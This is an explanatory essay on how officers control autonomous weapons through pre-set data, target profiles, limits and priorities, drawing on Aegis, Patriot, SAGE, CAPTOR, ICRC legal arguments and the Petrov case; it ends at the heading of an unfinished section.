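# Officers' choice of data and priorities as a safety control on autonomous weapons

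## What the officer sets and what the machine decides

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Examples include some naval mines, air defence systems in their automatic modes, and some loitering weapons, which search an area from the air until their sensors find something to strike. Because no person picks the individual target, much of the human control has to come earlier, when an officer decides what information the machine works from, what it may attack and what matters most. These decisions are meant to prevent unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the commander did not mean to attack.

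A weapon's settings are everything the officer fixes in this way, before or during use. They include tactical data, the information the machine uses to make decisions (radar tracks, friend-or-foe replies, target lists, maps, libraries of known threats). They also include limits the machine may not breach, such as an area, a duration, a type of target or a number of shots, and priorities, which rank or weight some targets or aims above others. Control set in advance means that people control a weapon only through its settings, and nobody decides on individual attacks.

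The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, ran on settings alone. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a mine anchored to the ocean floor with an upward-looking sonar. It filtered out surface ships and released a homing torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. That sound was its target profile, the set of sensor readings that a machine treats as a valid target. CNAS rates the risk of an unintended engagement as extremely low, and two of its three reasons do not depend on the mine's electronics: no civilian objects were present at its operating depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and stayed out of them.

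Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a debate in which no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, partly because people treat autonomy as one property of a whole weapon. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, separate four functions (trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility), each of which can be autonomous or not. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, but a person chose its target. The Samsung SGR-1, a sentry gun, finds targets with motion detectors but cannot fire by itself. Under US Directive 3000.09, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has already selected the target or the specific group of targets, so a homing missile does not count as an autonomous weapon even though nobody steers it.

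### One attack, stage by stage

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the detect-to-engage sequence, or the kill chain. Suppose an air defence battery (a group of radars and missile launchers) is guarding an airfield when several objects appear at the edge of its radar coverage.

To detect targets, the battery has to turn raw radar returns into tracks, each with a position, course, speed and height. Machines took over this step gradually. In *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*, the retired navy captain Boslaugh recounts the design of the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), the computer network that the US Navy began putting on its warships in the early 1960s. Its operators marked each blip on a radar screen by hand and sent the coordinates to the computer. The radar that the Navy developed to work with NTDS now detects and tracks targets automatically.

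Next the battery must identify each track as friendly, hostile or unknown. A computer can do this by comparing the track with the evidence it holds, such as a coded reply from an aircraft's transponder, a filed flight plan, or a speed and height typical of a missile. Weapons that search for ships or vehicles compare sensor readings with a library of approved targets, and CNAS notes that they will not start an attack on anything not in it. The officer's choice of data matters most at this stage, because the computer can only compare a track with evidence that somebody has given it.

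The NTDS specification called for the computer to rank hostile and unknown tracks by relative threat and recommend a gun, a missile system or an interceptor aircraft for the most dangerous. This ranking depends on priorities that radar data can't supply. If a fast missile is heading for an empty runway and a slower one for the fuel depot, which ranks first depends on how much weight speed is given relative to the value of what is under threat.

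The decision to attack comes next. A person can make it, the machine can make it while a person has a chance to block it, or the machine can make it alone, based on its settings.

Firing a missile involves several tasks. To control missiles from NTDS consoles, Navy engineers had to reproduce the work of older equipment, which Boslaugh describes in *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS*. That equipment calculated whether, where and when a missile could reach the target, monitored the missile system before and after firing, and continuously checked for unsafe conditions and flagged them. After launch, a fire-and-forget missile homes in on its target without help.

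The last item on Boslaugh's list is assessing whether the missile hit and whether the target needs another. A computer can do this from radar data, and its assessment returns the battery to an earlier stage.

So machines can perform every stage, at least to some degree, and CNAS records that the US military went on to deploy systems that combine all of them. The stages at which people are involved vary from weapon to weapon and from hour to hour.

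### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, the machine attacks without supervision. The CAPTOR mine, for example, needed no further oversight once its crew had laid and activated it.

These modes are points on a longer scale. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided automation into ten levels. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, reproduces them. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves (a human in the loop). At level 6 the operator has a restricted time to veto (a human on the loop), and a window of two seconds qualifies as well as one of two minutes. From level 7 upward the computer acts first,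 and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports afterwards. At level 10 it disregards the operator.

A single weapon can work in several modes. The Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system since the early 1980s, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Hawley and colleagues describe switching to automatic for a ballistic missile attack as trading control to the computer. In both Gulf wars, crews shot down ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored. Designers gave the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system automatic modes for raids too large or too fast for people to handle. Both systems can also return quickly to human control, which CNAS considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. Whether the Patriot is "an on-the-loop weapon" therefore depends on the mode its crew is using.

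The labels also don't show how much thought the person contributes. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to the United Nations talks on these weapons as arguing that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each recommended strike exercises little or no judgment.

### Supervisory control

The choice of data and priorities fits Sheridan's older theory of supervisory control, which began with a problem in space flight. A signal to a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours to arrive, so a controller on the ground cannot steer by hand. Sheridan proposed that the person on the ground set the goals and a computer on the craft handle the moment-to-moment work. An officer with a loitering weapon beyond radio range is in much the same position. An officer facing a missile that arrives in seconds has a similar problem, but the delay comes from human reaction time.

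The supervisor has five functions in the version that Hawley and colleagues apply to air defence:

- *Plan*: choose the options that will achieve the overall goals.
- *Teach* (or instruct): set the computer's mode and parameters, or change its software.
- *Monitor*: divide attention among the displays and check that the process is running as it should.
- *Intervene*: interrupt with new instructions, or take direct control.
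- *Learn*: use experience to predict better how the process will behave.

In a shorter statement in *Automation*, Sheridan calls teaching "programming" and adds diagnosing problems as a sixth function. The functions form nested loops. Monitoring repeats constantly. An intervention usually leads back to teaching, because the operator has to give the machine a new goal, and learning leads back to planning before the next event.

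Settings belong to planning and teaching. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan includes goals, constraints, contingencies and assumptions among the things a supervisor sends to a remote machine. In a weapon, the priorities express the goals, and the limits are the constraints. Much of the tactical data consists of assumptions, such as that the map is current or that friendly aircraft will answer the transponder signal. Sheridan (2020) writes in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* that the instructions typically take the form of a rule: if the sensors register a certain pattern, take one action, otherwise do something else. The target profile is the "if" part of such a rule. Sheridan also suggests that as computers take over more of the planning, the last task left to people may be to decide what is good and what is not. For a weapon, people do this by setting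 its priorities.

In Sheridan's scheme, the supervisor not only plans and teaches but also watches, steps in and learns, while the machine reports its progress and difficulties. Control set in advance relies on planning and teaching and can omit the other functions entirely, as the CAPTOR did. Where a person does watch, they may monitor poorly, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

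### SAGE and the Naval Tactical Data System

Officers were managing a machine's data and priorities before Sheridan published his theory. In the 1950s, the US Air Force built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, a network of computers for defence against Soviet bombers. *Sage*, an account by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, engineers who worked on the system, describes a direction centre with more than a hundred officers and airmen, most of them at consoles connected to a computer. The computer tracked aircraft and guided weapons, while people made tactical judgments such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons.

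Identifying aircraft depended heavily on the data people had entered into the computer beforehand. The manufacturer's manual, IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), describes the procedure. All military and commercial flights had to file flight plans. Staff entered the plans, the computer continuously matched them against radar returns, and a program counted each aircraft's departures from its course and alerted personnel to each one. Aircraft approaching the coast also had to keep to set corridors and give prearranged check words. An airliner whose plan never reached the computer would have lacked one of the main signs that it was harmless, however well the radar and software worked.

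The designers of NTDS, Commanders Irvin McNally and Edward Svendsen, faced the same problem on ships, where a task force might have to follow hundreds of aircraft at once. They wanted a machine that would do the repetitive work and leave human judgment in place. It would list the most threatening attackers in order but would not pull the firing key. Operators could filter their displays to show, for example, only air tracks or only the targets their own ship was following. Many experts advised Svendsen to wire the programs permanently into the hardware for speed. He and McNally refused because they expected to change the programs constantly and did not want to rebuild the machine each time. That decision matters for any control that works through settings, because such a control is of little use if nobody can change the settings when the situation changes.

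The division of labour then shifted. From 1960 Navy engineers worked out how to move missile control onto NTDS, and a new panel let an officer at an NTDS console choose the missile type, load the launcher and fire. The firing key was now part of the computer system, but an officer still operated it. On land, CNAS notes, SAGE could later send updates to the weapons without a person in between.

### Five ways to fail

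People who worry that a weapon will "run amok" may mean any of at least five failures, and the officer's settings work better against some than others.

In one kind of failure, the machine follows incomplete instructions. An officer gives a loitering weapon a search area and the profile of a missile launcher, but forgets that an allied army uses the same launcher and will drive through the area that afternoon. The weapon works as designed and destroys an allied launcher. Better settings would have prevented this.

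The machine can also misread the scene. Hawley and colleagues report that the Patriot succeeded against ballistic missiles but also made an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, particularly in the 2003 Iraq war. They attribute these attacks to misclassified tracks. An officer's settings protect against this error only if they do not depend on the classification. For example, a rule that permits fire only at missiles does not protect a friendly aircraft that the computer has labeled a missile. A corridor in which the battery may not fire at anything protects the aircraft as long as the pilot stays inside it.

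Hardware and software also break. In trials of the Navy radar that was to feed NTDS, the part that reported which way the antenna was pointing failed about every 50 hours because its miniature light bulbs burned out. An officer's choice of data and priorities cannot prevent such failures, so engineers have to guard against them. NTDS ships carried at least two of every item whose failure could shut the system down. A limit on time or number of shots can still contain the damage, as long as the faulty component is not the one that enforces the limit.

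An enemy could deceive the machine by parking a decoy with the shape and heat of a missile launcher beside a school. A stricter target profile may not help much, because the enemy would build the decoy to match it. A no-strike zone around the school would still rule out a strike there, however convincing the decoy was, but only if the school is on the officer's map.

Finally, systems can interact badly even when each does what its officer intended. For example, one computer might steer a friendly interceptor towards a bomber through airspace where another computer fires at anything fast and inbound. Officers can prevent this by coordinating the settings of both systems. NTDS helped with this by showing every ship in the network which weapon was assigned to which target. However, officers cannot set the enemy's machines, so this kind of control can do little about interactions between opposing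 systems.

The Pentagon had to judge whether tight settings made the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System safe enough to field. Developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers, the weapon could fly 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles, and attack only what matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but CNAS reports that defence officials never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area grew or the mission lengthened. A radio link to an operator could have reduced this concern, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weak point to attack.

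## The case for control set in advance

Defenders of control set in advance accept that some weapons, such as the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, are too risky to field even with tight settings. They argue that when the settings are good enough, the officer who chose them controls the weapon, and that approving each shot would add little or be impossible.

Deveraux (2026) makes the boldest version of the argument in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College. Deveraux argues that people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions, and decide when and where to use them. In Deveraux's view, people who debate whether a human is in the loop focus on the seconds after activation and ignore the planning that came before. Deveraux quotes Joseph Chapa, the US Department of the Air Force's first chief responsible AI ethics officer, who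 wrote that whether there is a human in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop."

Taken literally, the slogan would count even a weapon launched with careless settings as under control, because somebody designs and launches every weapon. Deveraux's practical proposals are more demanding. The Pentagon would write down what a commander must do before launch, and would accept planning by a trained and certified staff as the human judgment that US policy requires.

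The comparison with older weapons is more persuasive. A gunner who shells an enemy headquarters does not choose what each shell fragment hits. In 2018 the US delegation to the United Nations talks argued that using an autonomous weapon confined to such a headquarters complex would be analogous. The analogy holds if everything inside the boundary is a legitimate target. It weakens if the boundary includes a road that civilians use, because the weapon, unlike a shell, is then expected to tell one vehicle from another.

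Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, wrote the CNAS paper of 2021, and his main example is a weapon whose individual attacks nobody could realistically approve. An aircraft drops a dispenser that steers itself over a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions called skeets. Within seconds, each skeet finds and attacks an armoured vehicle. Approving every strike would take 40 operators. Work adds that a rule requiring live supervision of every weapon could push commanders back to less precise, unguided weapons, which might do more harm to bystanders. He proposes seven principles:

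1. A responsible chain of command directs every use of these weapons and lays down objectives, rules of engagement and limits.
2. Only people decide to start a sequence of actions that may kill, and this includes activating an autonomous weapon.
3. People remain responsible for the use of force and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine.
4. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must know enough about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether civilians are present.
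5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it alone within authorised bounds.
6. If the weapon picks its target as part of a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack, people have exercised enough judgment. Keeping a person in or on the loop is optional.
7. Commanders act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and they investigate every unintended attack on noncombatants.

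Most of the argument rests on the claim that one deliberate decision can cover everything the weapon does afterwards. The skeets support this only in part, because their operator has already picked out the group of vehicles. US policy classes the skeets as semi-autonomous for that reason. When a weapon searches for targets that nobody has picked out, its settings have to determine which targets it attacks, in place of the operator's choice.

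### The procedure, step by step

An officer who controls a weapon in advance works through about eight steps. The weapon might be, for example, a loitering munition that will hunt mobile missile launchers in a valley.

The officer first decides which sources of data the weapon may use. The weapon might act only on its own radar and camera, or it might also accept coordinates from a patrol on the ground. If a map is a year old and a school has opened since, the officer has to update it or leave it out. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes giving the machine a baseline of what planners know about both forces, the weather and the terrain. The machine can then identify where its sensor readings differ from the baseline.

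The officer can also set a target profile and a no-strike list. A profile can combine readings such as heat, weight, density, speed, electromagnetic signature and images, according to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The more readings a target has to match, the fewer other objects will match by accident. The no-strike list can include schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be. Deveraux suggests that policy could forbid autonomous attacks on people and on wheeled military vehicles that a machine might confuse with civilian ones.

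The officer then sets the area, the duration and the number of shots. Boulanin and colleagues explain that a larger area and a longer flight make the outcome less predictable, because the weapon covers more ground and the scene has more time to change. The valley might be full of enemy crews at noon and refugees at dusk. Limiting the number of shots caps the number of mistaken strikes, though it doesn't make a mistake less likely. Fail-safes back up these limits by making the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it crosses a boundary or malfunctions.

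The ranking applies only to targets that the limits allow. Armies already use an attack-guidance matrix, a table of instructions for artillery and other supporting fire for each phase of an operation and each type of munition. Deveraux would adapt it for autonomous weapons. On the first night the officer might rank air defence radars above missile launchers, then reverse the order once the radars are gone.

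The staff can now rehearse in simulations. Devitt recommends changing the speed of simulated events to suit human attention, by slowing a cyber weapon's split-second responses until a commander can examine each one and speeding up a long undersea patrol on which almost nothing happens. If the simulated weapon attacks something the commander would have spared, the staff change the settings and run the simulation again.

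The next step is deciding who may order activation. Deveraux would let a joint task force or a division activate weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could activate less controversial ones. Deveraux argues that reserving the decision for the secretary of war or a regional commander, though simpler, would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that few units could use.

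The officer can watch the weapon in flight only while a radio link works. An enemy can jam that link, so Boulanin and colleagues want planners in contested areas to rely more on tight limits and fail-safes.

Finally, the officer revises the settings or stops the weapon. Deveraux also wants units to report mishaps to a formal database after the mission, as they do for aviation safety, so that the next officer can learn from them.

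Five of these steps come before activation, which defenders of the procedure see as its main strength. A commander, a lawyer and an engineer can argue for a week about whether a certain truck belongs in the target profile, while a sailor at a console may have only seconds.

### Doctrine statements on Aegis ships

Armed forces already rely on control set in advance when they use certain weapons under defined conditions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Aegis, Patriot, the Phalanx ship-defence gun and Harpy-class loitering munitions as examples.

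Aegis gives officers the most say over those conditions. Paul Scharre, a researcher at CNAS, visited the centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, where the US Navy trains Aegis crews, and he describes the system in *Army of None* (2018). A computer called Command and Decision controls the ship's radar and weapons. The ship's own officers load it with rules, called doctrine statements, that set which radar tracks the system may engage and how much of the engagement it may carry out alone.

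There are four settings. On Manual, people direct the engagement themselves. On Semi-Auto, the computer works out part of the firing solution, the calculations needed to hit the target. The computer does more on Auto SM, but on both settings a person must act before the ship launches a missile. On Auto-Special, the system fires at any threat that meets its parameters unless somebody intervenes. Officers can mix these settings, so one statement might put aircraft under Auto SM while another puts cruise missiles, which leave less time to react, under Auto-Special.

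The work begins months before a ship deploys. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors considers the mission, the intelligence and the region, and recommends statements to the captain. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may carry different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because its crew expects Chinese missiles rather than Iranian ones. Some statements are for times when the crew can examine each contact, and others are for saturation, when more threats arrive than the operators can handle. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the training centre, told Scharre that he would test how his saturation statements overlapped, then group them so that one button activated them all.

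When the ship arrives in its area of operations, the crew switches the doctrine on with the weapons disabled. A key called the Fire Inhibit Switch cuts the voltage to the weapons, so no software can launch a missile. The crew can then see whether anything nearby would have triggered a shot. Only the captain may activate doctrine, or delegate that authority in writing to the tactical action officer on watch. Scharre argues that captains use the statements to make their own decisions about certain threats ahead of time, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 chose among a handful of modes whose rules other people had written years earlier.

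Scharre watched a crew run simulated engagements on each setting. A manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. On Auto-Special, the missiles launched a few seconds after the crew turned the key to enable firing, and the tactical action officer locked the weapons again right after the launch. In a last run, the crew destroyed its own missile in flight. So even on the most automatic setting, people could block a launch or stop a missile after it had launched.

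Doctrine can also prevent a shot that a person would have taken. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for a fighter, even though it was flying its normal route and its transponder was working. Scharre argues that the ship would not have fired under well-crafted doctrine. He may be right, but that depends on the rules, and badly written ones could have made the ship fire even sooner than the crew did.

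Scharre also points out that in the nearly thirty years between the Vincennes disaster and his book, Aegis ships had no similar accident. This is weaker evidence for doctrine than it seems. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, and would activate it only if he expected a fight. If other captains did the same, the good record comes mostly from ships under manual control. Scharre acknowledges a related weakness in tests with the weapons disabled. They show how the rules work in peacetime, but war brings situations the crew has never tested.

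### Three rules and four radar contacts

This example shows how doctrine statements sort contacts. The settings are those of Aegis, but the rules and numbers are invented. A destroyer is sailing with a hostile coast to its west and an airliner route to its north-east. The captain has activated three rules. The computer checks them in order and applies the first one that fits. Bearings are directions from the ship, in degrees clockwise from north.

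- *Rule 1 (hold fire):* do not engage a contact that sends a valid friendly or civilian reply, or one that is above 6,000 metres on a bearing between 030° and 060°, where the airliners fly.
- *Rule 2 (Auto-Special):* fire no more than two missiles at a contact that sends no reply, is faster than 800 km/h, is below 100 metres, and is on a bearing between 240° and 330°.
- *Rule 3 (Auto SM):* prepare to engage any other contact that sends no reply, is faster than 400 km/h, and is on a bearing between 240° and 330°, and then wait for a person to fire.

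If no rule fits, the contact stays under manual control. Four contacts now appear on the radar:

| Contact | Speed | Height | Bearing | Reply | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,050 km/h | 15 m | 285° | None | Fires under Rule 2 unless somebody stops it |
| B | 830 km/h | 10,500 m | 045° | Civilian | Holds fire under Rule 1 |
| C | 900 km/h | 4,000 m | 300° | None | Prepares a shot under Rule 3 and waits |
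| D | 220 km/h | 60 m | 270° | None | Leaves the contact to the crew, because no rule fits |

Contact A behaves like a sea-skimming missile. B is probably an airliner, and Rule 1 would protect it because of its height and bearing even if its transponder failed. C could be an enemy fighter or a lost business jet, so the captain has reserved the decision about it for a person. D moves at the speed of a helicopter, and the crew will have to find out what it is.

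Suppose A is 20 kilometres away when it appears. At about 292 metres a second, it will reach the ship in 69 seconds. A crew that needs 45 seconds for a manual engagement could deal with A, but would then have only 24 seconds for a second missile flying beside it. The captain wrote Rule 2 for this situation. If two missiles appear together, the system also needs a priority, such as engaging the one that will arrive first.

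The captain settled all of this before any contact appeared. Defenders of control set in advance therefore hold that the captain decided to fire at A, even if nobody on the ship touched a button after A appeared.

### Advance control directives

An Aegis crew can watch the system apply its rules. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, asks how commanders can be responsible for machines that are too numerous or too fast to follow, or so slow that attention drifts. She models her proposal on the advance care directive, a document in which patients state which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. An advance control directive would set out what a machine may do while people cannot intervene, and the commander would approve it before deployment.

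Devitt lists nine items that such a document might contain. It would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can work in, the missions it may carry out and the legal obligations that apply. It would record the commander's goals, values and tolerance for risk, and separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised. It would also set out safety procedures, plans for recovering a damaged machine, and the records the machine must keep for later review.

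A signature alone would not make the commander responsible. In medicine, a directive carries more legal weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them with experts over time. Devitt applies the same test to commanders. Those who received only part of the relevant information, or signed under coercion, cannot bear moral responsibility for the result. Commanders also need to know when the machine is likely to be wrong. In Devitt's example, a sensor reports 95% confidence that it is looking at an enemy truck. That figure measures how well the image fits the sensor's model, and it may be unreliable in fog or when the sensor is looking at a cardboard cut-out.

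Devitt admits that the medical precedent is discouraging. There is a great deal of evidence that advance care directives don't affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life and few conversations are thorough enough to anticipate the changes. War is at least as hard to predict. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not change its mind about the agreement.

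This reply works best for narrow tasks. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and a torpedo that disables a ship. The reply works less well when events may not go as planned. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. Soldiers can abandon such a plan on the spot, but a machine that reliably keeps to its directive cannot. Devitt's idea is still a proposal, and she leaves its legal form to lawyers.

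### Limits, surroundings and supervision

Boulanin and colleagues also want users to set limits in advance, but they don't think settings alone are enough in most situations. The environment triggers an autonomous weapon, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will attack, where or when. To compensate, they argue, users need to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects where they use it and to exercise judgment about each attack.

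Users can control an autonomous weapon through settings that restrict its targets, area, time and effects. They can also control its surroundings by declaring and enforcing exclusion zones at sea and in the air, and by putting up barriers and warning signs on land. A third control is supervision by a person who can intervene. The project brought experts to Stockholm in June 2019 to try these measures on fictional but realistic cases on land, at sea and in the air, and no single combination suited every case.

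The main distinction to emerge was between weapons that attack objects and weapons that attack people. Settings and control of the surroundings might be enough for weapons that attack objects in some narrow circumstances, as seems to be the case with the CAPTOR mine. Boulanin and colleagues expect that weapons that attack people will probably always need a person in or on the loop. A soldier who is a lawful target when the officer activates the weapon may have surrendered by the time it attacks, and a profile built from technical readings does not reliably detect such changes. The Red Cross has since called for new law on autonomous weapons.

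Boulanin and colleagues also disagree with Deveraux about what counts as control. Deveraux includes the design of the weapon, but they argue that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, where the user can judge the circumstances of a particular attack. Their standard is more useful for judging an officer's settings, because designers cannot know which valley the weapon will search or who will be there that day.

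### What official policy requires

US policy does not settle this disagreement. The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons that let their users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," though a revision ordered in 2026 may change this. Scharre (2023) noted in a commentary that the phrase was unchanged from the earlier version and central to the US position at the United Nations. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials and analysts often cite such a requirement.

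Most of the directive's detailed requirements apply before a weapon reaches the field. Engineers must verify its hardware and software, then test it in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Several under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review proposals to develop autonomous weapons. Relevant personnel must be able to audit the system and explain how it works.

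The directive also covers settings directly, requiring a weapon to complete its attacks within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operators intend. On Deveraux's reading, a weapon that cannot do so must get new instructions from a person or, if it cannot reach one, destroy itself or return to base. Deveraux complains that the short document uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times and never specifies what commanders must do before using the weapon. The directive therefore permits control set in advance but does not establish how much is enough.

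Chinese military writing describes a similar division of labour, in which humans plan and machines execute. Such writing, like the American directive, is evidence of how an armed force wants its commanders to use machines, or how it wants others to think they do. Neither can show whether officers can enter detailed settings in the weapons in service, how carefully they choose those settings under pressure, or how often a machine has done something nobody planned. The case for control set in advance therefore has to rest on how weapons and crews perform.

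### What the case assumes

The captain of the destroyer controls what happens to the four contacts only if three assumptions hold.

One assumption behind control set in advance is that the settings express what the captain intends. Suppose contact D is a slow drone packed with explosives. The captain would want the system to engage it at once, but wrote the rules with fast missiles in mind, so the rules leave D to a busy crew.

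The case also depends on the data being accurate. If A is a friendly fighter flying home fast and low over the water with a dead transponder, the system will follow Rule 2 exactly and fire at it.

Finally, somebody has to be able to notice such a departure from the captain's intent in time to stop it. If the ship's missile flies at 1,000 metres a second and launches as soon as A appears, it will meet the fighter about 15 seconds later. The crew has that long to recognise the mistake and destroy the missile.

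## The case for a human decision at each attack

Critics of control set in advance expect the assumptions behind it to fail too often, especially on land and wherever people are the targets. They want a person to judge each attack as it happens, and they oppose using the weapon if nobody can. They argue from the law of armed conflict, from people's ability to notice what the rules' authors didn't foresee, and, more recently, from the difficulty of knowing what a trained AI model is aiming at.

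### The law and the moment of attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets two main tests for an attack. The first, distinction, allows attackers to strike combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. The second, proportionality, forbids them to attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, including calling off an attack if they learn it would fail either test.

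The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, applies it to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Its argument has three premises:

1. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the circumstances in which it takes place.
2. People must judge whether it is lawful, and they cannot delegate that judgment to a machine.
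3. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.

The ICRC concludes that commanders must judge in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. They must also allow for any relevant change they could reasonably foresee. Commanders using the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System would have had to consider everything in the search area that could be mistaken for a missile launcher. The ICRC believes commanders can make these judgments only under strict limits.

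The requirement for a human decision is stricter for some targets than for others. Tanks, warships and military radars are "military objectives by nature," and that status doesn't change from hour to hour. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how they are used. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A target profile that matched the bus while it carried soldiers would still match it afterwards. A profile is even less reliable for people, because they can surrender.

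Proportionality is difficult to settle in advance because both the civilian harm and the military advantage can change. Suppose a loitering weapon finds a missile launcher with a dozen refugees sheltering beside it. If the crew has already fired its missiles, destroying the launcher gains little and the strike is probably unlawful. If the crew is about to fire at a city, many military lawyers would accept some risk to the refugees. An officer setting rules beforehand could forbid any strike near a group of people, but that would also spare the launcher that threatens the city. If the officer permitted up to a dozen deaths, the weapon could also strike the empty launcher and kill the refugees for little gain.

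The officer who forbids both strikes still acts lawfully, so the legal argument does not rule out control set in advance. The ICRC does not claim that it does. To conclude that a person must judge each attack, critics must also assume that no officer can foresee enough about a particular battlefield. That assumption is plausible in a city but much less so in deep water, where CAPTOR mines were laid to attack submarines.

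### What rules leave out

The second argument is that war produces situations nobody listed in advance, and that a person on the spot can recognise that something is wrong and hold fire even if no rule mentions it. At the United Nations talks on these weapons in September 2026, Singapore's delegate said that a state can never really fix the exact circumstances of an attack beforehand, only the ones it intends or expects. The delegate gave a sudden change in the weather and an adversary's actions as examples (United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

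The best-known example used to argue for a human decision is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received satellite warnings. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later said he had been only about half sure. He thought the Americans would start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars had picked up nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches. Scharre opens *Army of None* with the case and remarks that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

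Petrov used his knowledge of how a nuclear war would probably start, which the computer did not have. The case shows that a person can do this under great pressure. But a rule could have done the same, because someone could have programmed the computer to flag as doubtful any attack of fewer than, say, 50 missiles that no radar confirmed. Nobody had thought to do so, and critics of control set in advance would say that nobody will have foreseen the next surprise either.

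Petrov also had no weapon to fire. He reported up a chain of command, and his superiors might have doubted the warning themselves, so it is not known whether a different report would have started a war. His one good decision also doesn't show how often officers in his position would get it right. Petrov told interviewers that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that colleagues trained to follow orders would have reported an attack. If he was right about them, the correct report depended on Petrov being on duty that night, and a rule that some officer must confirm each warning would not have been enough.

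Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a wrong decision he made in 2009 while leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a 27-hour battle in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

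Ramos thinks software that pointed out contradictions between his sources might have helped, but he wants people to keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. In one of his examples, a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to judge which from the child's behaviour and the context. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

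Ramos's own story only partly supports this conclusion. He had excellent troops, air support and working radios, yet his approval did not prevent the mistake. His sources may have been less independent than they seemed, since the machine-gunners confirmed a movement that the snipers had already reported, and the intercepts had led everyone to expect the enemy. The human decision did ensure that somebody answered for the result, because Ramos immediately told his commander that he was responsible, but an officer who had chosen a weapon's settings could have said the same.

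Petrov doubted his only source, while Ramos trusted several sources that agreed. Both reacted reasonably to what they knew. Researchers would have to compare people and settings over many similar decisions, including uneventful, unreported ones, to find out which make fewer mistakes.

### The intention gap

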